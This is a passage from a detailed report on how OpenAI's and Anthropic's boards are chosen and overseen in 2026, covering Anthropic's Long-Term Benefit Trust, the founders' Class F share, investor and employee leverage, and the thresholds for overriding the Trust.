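Much of the supervision is meant to happen outside court. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from Group must be available every quarter. If the Foundation proposes to give up some of its control, the 21 days' notice gives the state time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and seek a court order before the change takes effect, but California cannot veto the change itself. Ordinary board appointments don't require notice, so OpenAI could replace most of Group's board without telling Bonta first, as long as a majority remained independent.

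Jennings said after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". As of September 2026, neither she nor Bonta appears to have gone to court over these agreements. Not For Private Gain reviewed each commitment and marked several as potentially broken, including those on independence, resources for the Foundation and the priority of safety, but it mentioned no enforcement action by either office. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, but over alleged deception and harm to the state's residents rather than its duties as a charity.

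The two offices may have raised some of these problems in private. Neither they nor OpenAI has published anything about their regular meetings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attorneys general are satisfied, are pressing for changes or have turned to other work.

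## How does Anthropic's trust choose directors, and who chooses the trustees?

Anthropic's founders set up their own outside check on the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees also elect one another. No attorney general negotiated over control of Anthropic, because it was never a charity. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its new charter gave control of the other three seats to a company that seven of the co-founders own.

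### The Trust's form and powers

Anthropic explained in 2023 that becoming a public benefit corporation had not been enough, because that status does not make directors answerable to the public. If shareholders elect the whole board, they can vote out directors who give up profit for the public's sake. Anthropic wanted most of its directors to be chosen by people with no financial stake in the company.

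The Trust is legally a purpose trust, which has an aim instead of beneficiaries. Its aim is the same balance of profit and public benefit that the law requires of Anthropic's directors. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust, such as children for whom it holds property, can sue trustees who neglect them, but a purpose trust needs someone else to enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. No public official seems to supervise the Trust the way attorneys general supervise OpenAI's nonprofit.

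The trustees' formal power comes from a single share of Class T stock. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, they held 1,000 such shares until a charter amendment in September 2026 merged the shares into one. The merger made no practical difference, because the power belongs to the class regardless of the number of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public, states that Class T stock carries no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder matters. Its holder elects and can remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the authorised seats, counting empty ones.

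At first, the trustees could not elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. The company's charter increased the number of board seats they could fill in stages, as time passed and the company raised money. The last stage was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised more than twice that amount by November 2024, but the eight months ran from the board's determination, not from the day the money arrived, so the directors had some influence over the timing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, reports that the Trust has had its present right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

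*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports, citing the S-1, that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the company's leaders, and the charter in force before the listing entitled them to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Such notice gives the trustees time to speak to the directors they elected, or to replace them.

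The Trust can block most company decisions only indirectly, through Anthropic's board. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that the Swiss magazine Bilanz published in German, describes the Trust more broadly as able to block important decisions. If management wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, they would have to persuade directors to stop it, whereas OpenAI's safety committee could halt such a release itself. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others, who would then need to win a board vote and instruct the chief executive.

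All of this takes time, and it works only if the question reaches the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's management defer to the board on such a release. Without one, the trustees might learn of a release only when it was too late to replace any directors.

### How people become trustees

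Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a search of about a year. They were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Kanika Bahl, who runs the development charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; and Paul Christiano. The founders helped choose them, which Frazier thinks could help preserve the company's mission but could also make people doubt the trustees' independence.

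Since then the trustees have chosen new trustees themselves. Zinner reports that a majority of the existing trustees makes each appointment, after giving advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and may be reappointed without limit. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who contributes little, but a trustee who annoys the others may also not be reappointed, which is a weakness in a body whose role is partly to disagree with people.

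Anthropic also has a part in choosing trustees, though how large a part is hard to judge. When Richard Fontaine joined the Trust, Anthropic wrote that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Anthropic (2026) used the same wording when it announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment in January. Consultation could mean that the company reviews a candidate the trustees have already chosen, or that it suggests the candidate. In its announcements, Anthropic describes the new trustees' careers but says little about who first suggested them.

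The committee that receives the advance notice includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL, explains why this is allowed. Nasdaq normally expects a company to leave nominations to independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder can elect most of the board. The Trust is that holder, so although Anthropic created it to check management, it is also the legal reason a senior manager may sit on the nominating committee. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general keep Sam Altman off its equivalent committee.

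Anthropic's management learns who the next trustee will be before the appointment takes effect, and has a chance to object. This notice does not give it a veto, and nothing public suggests that Daniela Amodei has blocked a candidate.

The Trust's membership has changed almost completely since 2023. Matheny left that December and Christiano left in April 2024. Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, joined in June 2025. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 and left in August to become an Anthropic executive. By October 2026 Bahl and Robinson had also left, and Shah, who chairs the Trust, was the only one of the original five trustees remaining.

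Ben Bernanke joined the Trust on 9 July 2026. He chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, including during the 2008 financial crisis, and Anthropic also highlighted his research on the Great Depression. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined on 21 October, five days before Anthropic publicly filed for its listing. Stubbs belonged to one of the teams that discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he advises the US government on defence and technology as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists. Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

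These choices partly answer the complaint that self-electing bodies choose new members like themselves. Several of the first trustees had links to effective altruism, as did several members of OpenAI's old board. Their successors on the trust came from national security, law, economics and physics, and none of them is known mainly for research on AI safety.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its current membership supports this view, even though Anthropic's S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Christiano, the alignment researcher among the original trustees, now sits on the board that controls Anthropic's main rival. The Trust's main job is to judge people, though, and someone who has run a central bank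 or a large scientific project has had plenty of practice at that. But trustees also advise Anthropic on the risks of its technology, and the gap in AI safety expertise matters more for that work.

The Trust has often had fewer than its full five trustees, which gives each vote more weight. Three trustees remained after Cuéllar left in August 2026. If the majority rule in the prospectus already applied, any two of them could have chosen Stubbs. The Trust now has four trustees, so an appointment takes three votes, and a two-two split would leave the seat empty.

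### The directors the Trust has elected

The Trust has put four people on Anthropic's board. Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data software company Confluent, joined in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joined a year later. Only three trustees, Shah, Bahl and Robinson, were in office when each director joined, so two votes would have been a majority.

Chris Liddell followed in February 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and White House deputy chief of staff during Donald Trump's first term. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April.

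Very little is known about how the trustees found any of them. The announcement of Liddell's appointment left unclear who had chosen him. Anthropic wrote only that shareholders and the Trust elect its board, and loops worked out that he must hold one of the Trust's seats because other people held all the rest. In the same announcement, Daniela Amodei called his judgement and experience "exactly what we seek on our board". Her words could fit either a candidate the trustees found by themselves or a search in which management and the trustees worked from the same list.

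The four men's careers suggest what the trustees wanted in a director, or at least what they would accept. All four had held senior posts in large companies. Narasimhan comes from an industry that must show regulators that a product is safe before selling it, which is close to what Anthropic's critics want from AI developers. Liddell knew how a listed company manages its finances, and he had worked for the president who was again in office when he joined the board. Ordinary investors would have welcomed these qualifications too, so the appointments don't suggest that the Trust is at odds with the company's commercial plans.

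None of the four had a career in AI safety research. OpenAI has two such specialists, but neither has a vote on the board of its for-profit company, so the directors who vote on business decisions at both companies are mostly executives and financiers. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the Trust elected. Daniela Amodei chairs Anthropic's board, and Hastings is the lead independent director, the person who usually speaks for the outside directors when a member of management is chair.

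### The empty seat and the tie-break

The Trust's directors held a majority of the board's filled seats for less than seven weeks in 2026. When Narasimhan joined in April, they went from three of six seats to four of seven. Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May, apparently because of a conflict of interest, and they returned to three of six.

| Seats | Who filled them before the listing | Who fills them now | Directors in early October 2026 |
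|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Common shareholders | General shareholder vote | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| One | Preferred shareholders with voting rights | General shareholder vote | Yasmin Razavi |
| Four | The Trust | The Trust, with an extra approval for one seat | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and a vacancy |

When a board of six splits evenly, the proposal normally fails. But loops found that under Anthropic's charter before its listing, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the Amodeis and Razavi backed a proposal and the Trust's three directors opposed it, Dario Amodei could break the tie and pass it. The Trust's directors could not pass a proposal that the other three opposed.

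If the board had tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, he would presumably have had a conflict of interest, so the tie-break would not have applied. If he had kept his ordinary vote, the board could still have split three to three, and the attempt would have failed. If he had recused himself, a three-to-two vote would have been enough to dismiss him. The outcome could therefore have depended on whether he voted, a procedural question the two sides would have been unlikely to agree on during such a dispute.

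The vacancy also affects who can hold a meeting, because the default quorum for a seven-seat board is four. Four directors chosen by the Trust could meet and act alone, but three need at least one other director to attend.

The seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops urged the trustees to fill it, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor since. It is odd that the Trust left its own majority unused for so long, especially since it elected two trustees over the same months. The trustees may have been searching carefully, because the next director would join during the largest change in the company's history. Another possible reason is that one of the Trust's four seats requires extra approval, as Zinner reports. If that is the empty seat, the trustees cannot fill it alone. Even if it is not, the requirement matters because the three seats they can fill alone are one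 short of a majority.

The chief executive's tie-breaking vote may no longer exist. It was in the old charter, which Anthropic replaced for the listing. Press accounts of the new rules describe the share classes and elections in detail but do not say whether Anthropic kept the vote. If it did not, an even split on a board of six would now end in deadlock rather than in management's favour.

Another seat was also uncertain. Razavi, a venture capital investor, represented the holders of preferred shares, whose separate right to elect a director ended with the listing. A draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September named the Amodeis for two of the three seats that shareholders now fill and left the third name open, according to the text that the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026).

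### The founders' share

The listing created a second special share, which gives the founders control over those three seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock. Only Class A, which carries one vote per share, was for sale. The founders received a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

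At many founder-led technology companies, each of the founder's shares carries ten votes or so. The founder's grip on such a company loosens as it issues more stock or as the founder sells. Class F works differently, because its number of votes is not fixed. If all the other voting shares together have V votes, the Class F share has F votes, where

F / (F + V) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004 × V.

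The Class F share has about 1.004 votes for every vote that anyone else holds. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each in the offering that closed on 20 November. Those shares alone give the Class F share about 1.132 billion votes. If Anthropic sold another billion shares, the Class F share would gain about 1.004 billion votes, and the founders would still have 50.1% of the vote, plus the votes from any Class A shares they own.

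A company called the Founder LLC holds the share. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has long counted among its co-founders, is not a member. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's reply that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

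A majority of the seven decides how to vote the share, so choosing a director takes four of them, and the Amodeis need two allies. Popular AI reports that, under the terms in the S-1, if no majority of the remaining founders can agree, the Class F votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A shareholders vote. If 60% of the Class A votes favour a candidate and 40% oppose, the Class F votes split the same way and the overall result is still 60 to 40. Disagreement among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the other shareholders, which gives the seven a strong reason to settle their arguments in private.

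Founders leave the LLC if they quit, die, sell too many of their shares or lose their place for "cause". When two or fewer founders or successors remain, a transition period begins. When it ends, the Class F share loses its power and Anthropic's board divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms.

The staggered terms would matter mainly if the Trust's share also lost its power, because they would slow a takeover by hostile shareholders. While the Trust still elected four directors, other shareholders could never win a majority of the seats. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission acquires the Class T stock. The charter's public benefit provisions would still bind the directors.

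For now, the Trust and the founders together can elect the whole board, and the investors who bought shares in November can't elect anyone the founders oppose. On a full board, the founders' three directors would still need the vote of at least one director the Trust elected. This meaningfully limits the founders, but the limit is weaker while Kreps's seat is empty, and Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees side with them.

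### Private rules and independent people

Until the listing, outsiders could not verify much of this, because Anthropic had not published the agreement governing the trustees and a private trust does not have to make public filings of its own. Four days before Anthropic filed its S-1, the article in Bilanz described the Trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

The public charter also referred to a non-public "Voting Agreement" that the Trust had apparently signed. As loops pointed out, such an agreement could require the Trust to elect particular people, or people whom someone else had approved. There is no evidence that it did. But the right to elect four directors gives the Trust much less power if a contract already settles who they will be, so outsiders could not assess the Trust's central power without seeing the agreement.

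The listing disclosed many details, including the procedure for appointing trustees, the extra approval for one of the Trust's board seats, and Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee. Anthropic disclosed these facts only when securities law required it. It could have published them at any time since 2023, when it described the Trust as a way of making directors accountable.

Anthropic's argument that the trustees are independent rests mainly on money. They own no stake in the company and are not among its managers or investors, so they would lose no money by electing directors willing to delay a profitable model. The OpenAI Foundation is less independent in this respect because it owns a large stake in the company it oversees. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company board they elect, which Anthropic's trustees do not.

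Trustees who own no shares in Anthropic can still depend on it in other ways. They get most of their information about the company from the company itself, which also has a say in choosing their fellow trustees. They may also hope to work there, as Cuéllar went on to do within seven months of becoming a trustee. A trustee with no shares who admires the founders might be slower to oppose them than an investor who fears losing money.

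The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-authors have the opposite worry about guardians who choose their own successors, which they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a self-perpetuating group of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. According to Fortune's summary of the paper, such guardians may harm investors and achieve the reverse of what they intended. The risk is lower with Anthropic's trustees than it was with the Ben & Jerry's directors, because the trustees choose directors and do not make the company's decisions themselves. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers.

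That protection for investors is a weakness from the public's point of view, and it makes the quality of the Trust depend on whom the trustees pick. Frazier called the selection of five people for such a task "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. The trustees have chosen every new member since, and they will next choose the Trust's fifth member.

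## What say do investors and employees have?

No investor or employee group has the right to appoint a director at OpenAI or Anthropic. Both groups can influence who sits on the boards, because the companies depend on investors' money and employees' work. Anthropic's investors elected one director until the company listed its shares in November 2026. For the listing, Anthropic created special voting stock for its employees, who can join the founders in overriding the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

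### Microsoft's influence at OpenAI

After the crisis of November 2023, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let it attend meetings and read the board's papers. An observer would normally hear about a serious dispute much earlier than Microsoft heard of Sam Altman's dismissal. But the seat would probably not have helped Microsoft in 2023, because the four directors who dismissed Altman kept their plans from the rest of the board.

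Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying that the new board had made enough progress for an observer to be unnecessary. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain were examining the two companies' partnership at the time. Pressure from these regulators explains the timing better than trust in the new board, though Microsoft may well have trusted it. The seat was also awkward because an observer sees confidential plans and the two companies sell rival products. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report later that month. Apple was reportedly about to become an observer too, but did not. Microsoft lost little by leaving, since OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

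When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI Group, worth roughly $135 billion. It still had no board seat, because the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the directors. Microsoft's clearest formal power over the board is its share of the vote to remove directors. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove some directors if two-thirds of those shareholders agree.

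Given the shareholdings in October 2025, Microsoft could have blocked such a removal by itself. If every share has one vote and the Foundation's 26% does not count, removing a director requires the votes of about 49% of all shares. Shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation held only 47%. If the Foundation's shares do count and it opposes the removal, those shareholders would have needed Microsoft's votes even more.

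A veto of this kind can keep a director in place but cannot put anyone on the board. It would also be lost if OpenAI issued enough new shares to shrink both stakes by about 7%, because the remaining shareholders could then reach the lower threshold without Microsoft. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, so the stakes have probably shrunk by more than that.

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI matter more than its vote. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, and Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032. OpenAI had also needed Microsoft's consent to replace Microsoft's claim on profits with ordinary shares. Microsoft received a large stake in the negotiations but no board seat. It may not have wanted a seat much, since having one would have drawn more attention from regulators, and it had already influenced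 the choice of directors without one in 2023.

### The seat Anthropic's investors lost

Before Anthropic's listing, the holders of its voting preferred stock elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, which generally entitles them to be paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold.

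Razavi had some influence beyond her vote. As loops explains, if Anthropic issued certain kinds of stock without her approval, such as stock for a new employee option plan, provisions protecting existing investors from dilution took effect. Earlier charters gave her more influence by requiring either Razavi or 61% of the directors to approve certain decisions, which were listed in a confidential agreement. On a board of five, 61% means four directors, so three could not have approved such a decision over her objection.

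Since the listing, the founders have controlled the investors' former seat through their Class F share. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' special stock. Existing investors therefore voted to give most of their future voting power to the founders. In return, they could expect a listing, which would let them sell their shares on a public market.

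Anthropic's two largest business partners have no vote on directors. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares that the banks running the sale could buy. Both hold Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one. (At OpenAI, Class N is the Foundation's controlling stock.) Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12%. This is below the figure in the final prospectus, so the cap may use a different measure of ownership.

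Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake on the market, the buyers would have votes that Amazon did not, but they still could not outvote the founders.

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Microsoft now has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic but cannot appoint a director at either. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic also put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund. Those shares are Class N too, so the fund's managers cannot use them to influence the board.

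### How money can influence a board without a vote

Investors who cannot elect directors can still put financial pressure on a board, whoever is on it, by attaching conditions to their money. Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round won the right to ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

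The investors got part of what they wanted. OpenAI removed the limits on their returns, partly because of their money, but under pressure from the attorneys general it left the appointment of directors to the nonprofit.

Anthropic's funding agreements could influence its directors in a similar way. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo. If the board delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, Anthropic might miss a target and lose money it needed for computing power. Directors would have to consider that risk even if Google never contacted them. The published contracts leave out the targets, so outsiders cannot work out how long Anthropic could delay a model without missing one.

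Suppliers have similar leverage. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes in place of cash rent for chips. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it is 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", an extra $40 million a year per $1 billion of notes. Five of the seven companies in the private sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

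Anthropic is in a strong position to resist such pressure for now. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale. Together, that is more than three times the roughly $71 billion in contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026. But its longer-term commitments total about $900 billion, so even if it spent all its cash on them, around $650 billion would have to come from customers or new financing. Investors' opinions of the board will matter more if revenue grows too slowly to cover that amount.

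A planned stock market listing can also change what a company looks for in a director, as OpenAI's choice of two bank chief executives suggests. No investor had a vote on them, but a board can choose directors it expects future shareholders to want.

Buyers of Anthropic's shares showed little sign of demanding more than that. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The company charged $83 and sold more shares than it had planned, even though it had warned that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect the election of directors. Investors have accepted similar terms elsewhere. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Ritter also found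 that since 1980, technology companies with several classes had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

Strong demand suggests that investors could not have won a board seat by threatening not to invest. Their preferences may still have had an effect. They might have worried more about their lack of votes if the trustees had chosen critics of the AI industry instead of experienced executives.

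### Why employees' threats to leave carry weight

An AI company can usually replace one researcher but not most of its staff at once. They know how its models work and how to train the next ones, and competitors are eager to hire them. A threat to resign is most convincing when many people make it together, have somewhere to go and would lose little by leaving. OpenAI's employees met the first two conditions in November 2023, when nearly all of them signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft.

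A planned share sale complicated the third condition. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, almost three times its valuation of about $29 billion earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and because shares in a private company are hard to sell, many employees stood to lose a rare chance to turn theirs into cash.

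The planned share sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back quickly, whatever they thought of the complaints against him. It also gave them a reason not to carry out their threat to leave, since a mass departure would have made their OpenAI shares nearly worthless. Microsoft reduced that risk to their finances by offering to match their pay. Employees with shares to sell would do best if the board gave in before anyone had to leave, which it did. The sale went ahead in early 2024.

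Employees had reasons besides money to sign. Many liked Altman, feared for their projects or thought the board had behaved badly, and a signature does not show which reason mattered most. But because so many of them had the same financial incentive, the number of signatures is weak evidence about whether Altman had misled the directors.

The letter also helped Bret Taylor get onto the board. As far as is publicly known, employees have not had comparable influence on any later appointment. A threat to resign works best in a crisis, when employees with many separate disagreements unite behind one demand. Researchers who leave one at a time put much less pressure on a board. OpenAI kept losing safety staff after 2023, and its directors could treat each departure as a personal decision.

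Employees do not elect a director at OpenAI or Anthropic. The three employees on OpenAI's board before the crisis did not represent the staff, because the directors had elected them. Anthropic's employees can vote any Class A shares they own in the general election for three seats, but the founders' share outweighs all the others.

Anthropic's listing has also changed its employees' incentives. Staff who can sell on a public market do not need to wait for a private sale, so one disputed dismissal is less likely to make them lose their only chance to sell. But a fight between the trustees and the founders could push down the share price within minutes. Every employee with stock would see the loss and might grow impatient for a settlement.

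### What Class E stock lets employees vote on

Anthropic issues Class E stock to employees other than the co-founders. The stock has no claim on profits and, according to Anthropic, carries a vote "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". These matters do not include electing directors, because the Trust and the general vote fill every seat.

The future of the Trust appears to be one matter employees can vote on. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. Class E votes therefore seem to prevent the founders from overruling the Trust alone, but allow them to do so if they can persuade the staff.

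An employee who goes to work for a rival loses this stock, according to Rijo. If Anthropic's employees left together for another AI company, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, they would put enormous pressure on the board but give up their formal say over the Trust. The rule also keeps a competitor from gaining influence over Anthropic by hiring its employees.

Employees with Class E stock are still not independent of management, because Anthropic's leaders decide whom to hire, pay more and promote. In a dispute between the trustees and the chief executive, these voters would be working for the chief executive. But they would know far more than most shareholders about how Anthropic treats safety in practice, so they could be a useful check if the founders wanted to weaken the Trust for commercial reasons.

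### The votes needed to override the Trust

Anthropic did not at first say how large a supermajority shareholders would need to override the Trust. The numbers became public in 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from the state of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* sets out two ways for shareholders to approve a change.

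Shareholders could approve the change in either of two ways. The first was a class-by-class vote, which initially required majorities of the founders' voting common stock, the Series A preferred stock (from Anthropic's first large funding round) and the other voting preferred stock. From a year after the Trust gained its full powers, this vote required 75% of the founders' stock, 75% of the other voting preferred stock and 50% of the Series A. The second was a combined vote, which required 75% of all votes at first and 85% after the same date. Neither count included non-voting preferred stock or the Trust's own Class T stock.

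To see how the two methods differed, suppose there were 1,000 votes, of which the founders had 300, employees and other holders of common stock had 200, Series A investors had 100 and other preferred investors had 400. The table uses these invented holdings and, for the earlier charter, the higher thresholds. Its last row shows the arrangement since the listing, as Mowshowitz describes it.

| Method | Founders | Employees | Outside shareholders |
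|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier charter, class by class | 225 of 300 votes | None | 50 of 100 Series A votes and 300 of 400 other preferred votes |
| Earlier charter, all votes together (850 needed) | At least 150, if everyone else agrees | At least 50, if everyone else agrees | At least 350, if everyone else agrees |
| Since the listing | Support of the founders, who normally need four of seven to direct the Class F vote | Support through Class E stock | None |

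In the example, the class-by-class method takes only 575 votes out of 1,000, as long as they come from the right people. Employees could not have stopped it, but some of the founders could have. If seven founders had equal holdings, any two could have stopped it by refusing, because the other five would have held only about 71% of the founders' stock, short of the required 75%.

The earlier charter had another safeguard, which was probably more important. At least 75% of Anthropic's directors, or six on a board of seven, also had to approve any charter change affecting the Trust. Once the Trust had elected four of the seven, at least three of those four would have had to agree to weaken it. The trustees could also have removed any director they expected to vote for such a change. AI Lab Watch concluded that this would protect the Trust well against changes to the charter, but not necessarily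 against changes to the separate trust agreement.

Stein-Perlman also noticed an apparent contradiction between a clause setting out the majorities needed to change the Trust's powers and another that seemed to forbid Anthropic from removing those powers while the Class T stock existed. According to loops, by September 2026 the charter had no way to override the Trust without its consent. Under the charter, the Trust could convert its special stock into ordinary shares only if the trustees agreed and several classes of shareholders approved. loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Anthropic published that agreement with its S-1 the following month, according to Rijo's list of the exhibits.

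The founders' new share of the vote would have made it much easier for them to win an override by all shareholders. If the old 85% threshold applied to today's general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points from the 49.9% that belong to Class A shareholders. That is about 70% of the Class A votes, including those the founders cast with their own shares, so holders of slightly more than 30% could block the change.

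If the founders need employees' votes instead, public shareholders cannot block them. How well the Trust is protected then depends on the size of the employee majority required. At 51%, the founders could win even with a bitterly divided staff, while at 85%, about one vote in six would stop them. Employees are also easier for the founders to reach than thousands of investors and funds, and they can organise quickly, as OpenAI's staff did over a weekend in 2023.

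### Does the override leave the Trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman raised this possibility in a post on AI Lab Watch before he had seen the charter. He argued that shareholders may never need to use the override, because trustees who expect to be overruled may never do anything shareholders dislike. He also worried that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach the threshold. He suspected that Anthropic was keeping the terms private because they would make it look bad.

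The worry about Amazon and Google now looks weak, because the 2024 charter excluded non-voting preferred stock from the count and both companies' current shares have no ordinary vote. Stein-Perlman treated the charter's lack of serious problems as minor good news. He remained concerned about a clause that lets the company and some long-standing shareholders enforce the trust agreement, but enforcing an agreement normally means asking a court to make trustees follow its terms, a much narrower power than rewriting them.

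His main argument is stronger, although the concern is now the founders and employees, who have the power to overrule the Trust. The founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the Trust's directors are supposed to supervise. If those directors dismissed him over his co-founders' objections, and the staff took his side as OpenAI's did with Altman in 2023, the staff could help vote the Trust out of power rather than threaten to resign. Trustees would have good reason to consider that before acting.

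The trustees still have some power. To override them, the founders would have to agree among themselves and win over the employees, which is difficult if the trustees have a good case. The Trust can also act first by replacing directors, and the new board could stop a dangerous release or reveal a problem that management had hidden. An override a month later would not undo either. The trustees are weakest in a long dispute with a popular chief executive, and much stronger when they have evidence that would trouble the staff.

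Jesse Fried sees the override as a strength. He considers Anthropic's design sounder than OpenAI's because investors have a way out if the guardians behave badly. Unilever had no easy way out at Ben & Jerry's, where "basically these people could do whatever they wanted," Fried told Fortune. When the ice cream maker decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, several US states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total.

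OpenAI's investors have no similar recourse. They have limited power to remove OpenAI Group's directors but cannot remove the Foundation's. If the Foundation's directors made a disastrous decision, investors could only sell their shares, withhold new money or hope that an attorney general stepped in.

Fried made his argument in June 2026, before Anthropic's listing, and it has since weakened. Under the 2024 charter, an override needed the support of three-quarters of the main group of preferred shares in a class-by-class vote, which gave outside investors a real part in it. Now the founders and employees can apparently pass an override without them. A public shareholder who thinks the trustees are ruining the company has to either sell or persuade the founders to act.

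The founders have a financial reason to listen. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price, so a reckless decision by the trustees would cost them a lot of money. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg notes that the Class F share would let them keep their say even if they gave away 98%. A founder who did that would have about $400 million left at the same price. The more the founders give away, the less investors can rely on their financial stake to make them use the override.

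## How are candidates checked for conflicts of interest and past conduct?

Shares, a second job, a relative's employer or the hope of a future post can all bias a director. Before appointing someone, boards normally check for such interests and for anything in the person's past that might embarrass the company. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably do this too, but in their announcements they describe the people they chose without explaining how they checked them.

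### A normal vetting process

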